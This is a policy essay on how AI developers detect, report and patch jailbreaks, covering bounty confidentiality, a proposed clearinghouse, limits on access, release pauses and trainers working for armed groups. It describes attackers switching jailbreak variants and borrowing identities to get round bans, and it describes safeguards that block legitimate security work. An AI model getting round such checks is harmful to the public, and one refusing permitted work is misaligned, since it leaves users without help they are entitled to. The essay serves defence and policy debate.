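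Some developers don't even fix jailbreaks that are already public. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attacks on V4-Pro succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area tested.

Fixing a whole family of jailbreaks at once can save time. Suppose a family has 30 workable versions, and the developer needs ten days to notice each version and one day to block it. If attackers move to the next version each time, blocking all 30 takes 330 days. If the developer instead patches the whole family, it might need ten days to notice the first version and 14 more to build and test the patch, or 24 days in total.

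The developer can also do both, blocking the exact text on day 11 to stop people who only know how to paste it, then releasing the broader patch on day 24. But skilled users can infer from the quick block that the developer has noticed them, while they still have 29 other versions. If only a few experts seem to be using a jailbreak, it may be better to watch their accounts quietly and release the broad patch first. That would be a poor choice if one of them were close to getting something catastrophic.

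Broad patches also block more harmless requests than patches for a single jailbreak recipe, which may block almost none. If a developer handles ten million requests a day, one extra false alarm per thousand requests would block about 10,000 harmless requests daily.

### Reporting a jailbreak

A developer can't start any of these repairs until it hears about the jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that pay outsiders who find jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to the terms, which require a researcher to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit the jailbreak for grading against criteria the company doesn't share. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, it isn't clear whether the finder may warn the others.

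Confidentiality is useful because a working method for getting weapons advice shouldn't be on social media. But it is mostly unnecessary once every affected company has fixed the problem. After that, silence mainly protects the company's reputation, and it keeps outsiders from learning how often jailbreaks happen and how long fixes take. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, has asked why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

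Companies may also have legal reasons not to want reports. Legal scholars have warned that a record of known risks could help someone sue the developer for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this may help explain why some reports get no reply, though overworked safety teams could also be the reason.

After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a channel with more generous terms for reporting cyber jailbreaks. Anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement, and they can tell other affected companies and publish after agreeing on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic has no equivalent for biological or chemical jailbreaks, which they attribute to outside pressure rather than the size of the risk. The cyber channel doesn't pay, though Anthropic has warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak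 on a black market.

Google says disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, which included a thumbs-down button with a few labels and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither tool let them explain how the jailbreak worked, and Google promised no response to either kind of report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that fixes must take long, since a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

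Google is partly right. A developer can block one jailbreak recipe in a day, but making a model resist methods nobody has tried yet is slow work that a bounty can't finish. That is a reason to expect less from each report, but not to refuse reports, because a slow repair benefits even more from an early start.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to narrow their confidentiality agreements, publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and share jailbreak data with one another. In the longer term they propose an independent clearinghouse. It would:

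- take reports from anyone it had vetted
- grade them by one standard
- notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited period for repairs
- pay and credit the finders, and publish figures on how many jailbreaks people found and how long each company took to fix them

Software security has had a body like this, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other US universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI models into the centre's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if AI companies respond.

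A clearinghouse would stop two companies from each excusing its own jailbreak by pointing to the other's, because one body would see both. It would also collect the overlapping reports needed to estimate how many jailbreaks remain unknown. But it would hold unrepaired jailbreaks that criminals and foreign governments would want to steal, so it would need far better security than a typical research nonprofit has. Trainers from armed groups will not report the jailbreaks they teach, so a clearinghouse can help against private teaching only if an honest person finds the same jailbreak. That becomes more likely as more people look and get paid for looking.

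### What a patch leaves in place

Even a perfect patch can't reach open-weight copies. A developer can make its next release more resistant, but everyone who downloaded the old one can keep it. Davies says open-weight models are also 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

A patch also leaves people's jailbreaking skill intact. It looks much like another refusal to people as well trained as Boko Haram's AI units. How much it slows them down depends on whether it blocks one jailbreak recipe or a family of related ones.

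A fix also can't remove answers that people have already saved or printed. Someone who needed a single fact loses nothing when the jailbreak stops working, but bomb-makers who go back to the chatbot whenever something fails lose a good deal, because their saved answers don't cover new problems. Patches should therefore do more to disrupt long, difficult projects, which are often the most dangerous ones.

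A developer that finds a jailbreak late can at least try to learn what its model gave away. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly so that it can investigate jailbreaks. If ordinary conversations are stored only that long, the logs will cover most of the use of a jailbreak that someone posted last week, but only the last month of one that a group has used privately for a year. The developer could patch the flaw and still not know which weapons, targets or software its model had helped with. Longer retention would help, but it would mean storing more of innocent people's private conversations in one place that others might break into.

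### Controls on users, release and trainers

Patches can't remove people's skill at jailbreaking, so developers and governments also try to control who uses a model. Account bans take the least effort, but they depend heavily on identity checks, which a trained group can get round by borrowing identities. Each borrowed identity, though, involves another person who might be careless, talk or get caught.

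The Fable 5 suspension showed that a company may be unable to tell quickly which of its users are American and which are foreign. Such a company can't reliably recognise a banned user who returns under a new name.

Restricted access instead requires users to qualify before they can use a model. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5, which it reserves for defensive security work. This almost eliminates casual misuse, and a leaked jailbreak is useful only to the small number of people with access. The remaining danger comes from stolen accounts and untrustworthy employees. Restricting access also concentrates the benefits in large, well-connected organisations, although a small hospital or water company may need defensive help at least as much.

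Delaying a release keeps outsiders from exploiting a new model's jailbreaks for as long as the delay lasts, and gives testers time to find whole families of them first. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. A pause does nothing about models already in use, and it loses much of its value if another company releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards in the meantime.

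A delay that ends on a fixed date may also achieve less than one that ends when the safeguards pass a test. Amodei's condition for general release is of the second type, but "improved" is vague. An outside tester with an agreed severity scale could give it a definite meaning.

Governments, unlike AI companies, can also act against trainers. Arresting a trainer or cutting him off does the most damage to groups that rely on him for new jailbreaks after each patch. It does much less to a group whose members have already learned to find jailbreaks on their own, because they keep that skill, just as graduates of a training camp keep theirs after it closes. The best time to act might be shortly before a patch takes effect, when the trainer's pupils are about to need new advice.

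Evidence for such action could come from both AI companies and intelligence agencies. A company may see ten accounts in different places start using the same unusual technique in the same week, which would suggest that someone had taught it to them. An intelligence agency may know who travelled where that week. Neither is likely to recognise a training programme on its own. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports before publication. That promise covers only one company and one government, while the Boko Haram units used models from six companies.

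A general ban on teaching jailbreaks would be a mistake. Red teams also learn from one another, and many honest researchers already worry about the law because testing a model for harmful answers breaks most companies' rules. A law that scared them away from this work would leave developers with fewer reports and do little to deter a trainer who already belongs to a terrorist organisation. Governments have better grounds for pursuing people who teach on behalf of an armed group, whatever they teach.

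### What legitimate users pay

Safeguards most visibly interfere with legitimate work in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders do many of the same tasks. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories. It prohibits requests such as writing ransomware, and intends to allow ordinary debugging and secure coding. The two categories in between are low-risk tasks, many of which it blocks as a safety margin, and high-risk tasks that are also part of a security professional's normal job, such as penetration testing, in which a client hires someone to break into its own systems. Anthropic expects to block these high-risk tasks until it has better ways to recognise trustworthy users.

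Complaints about the safeguards began before the suspension. Fortune (2026) quoted Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the previous month, as calling them "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Anthropic wrote that many users found them too broad, and acknowledged that the repair that ended the suspension made the problem worse. To limit the disruption, the company sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, an older model, so a programmer usually gets a weaker answer instead of none.

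Refusing legitimate requests can also weaken security. A company that can't use the best model to check its own software may leave a flaw for an attacker to find, perhaps with a jailbroken copy of the same model. Users who meet too many refusals may switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards or to an open-weight model. A developer that expects to lose these users and their money will be tempted to set its classifiers more loosely than the risk justifies.

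Identity checks would help some users and burden others. A penetration tester who proved her identity might regain help that safeguards now block. Someone who has no official papers, or whose government punishes certain questions, might lose access or feel unsafe using the chatbot. Developers can limit this harm by requiring identification only for the most dangerous capabilities. Most people would then never need to identify themselves, because they never ask a chatbot for help with an exploit or a pathogen.
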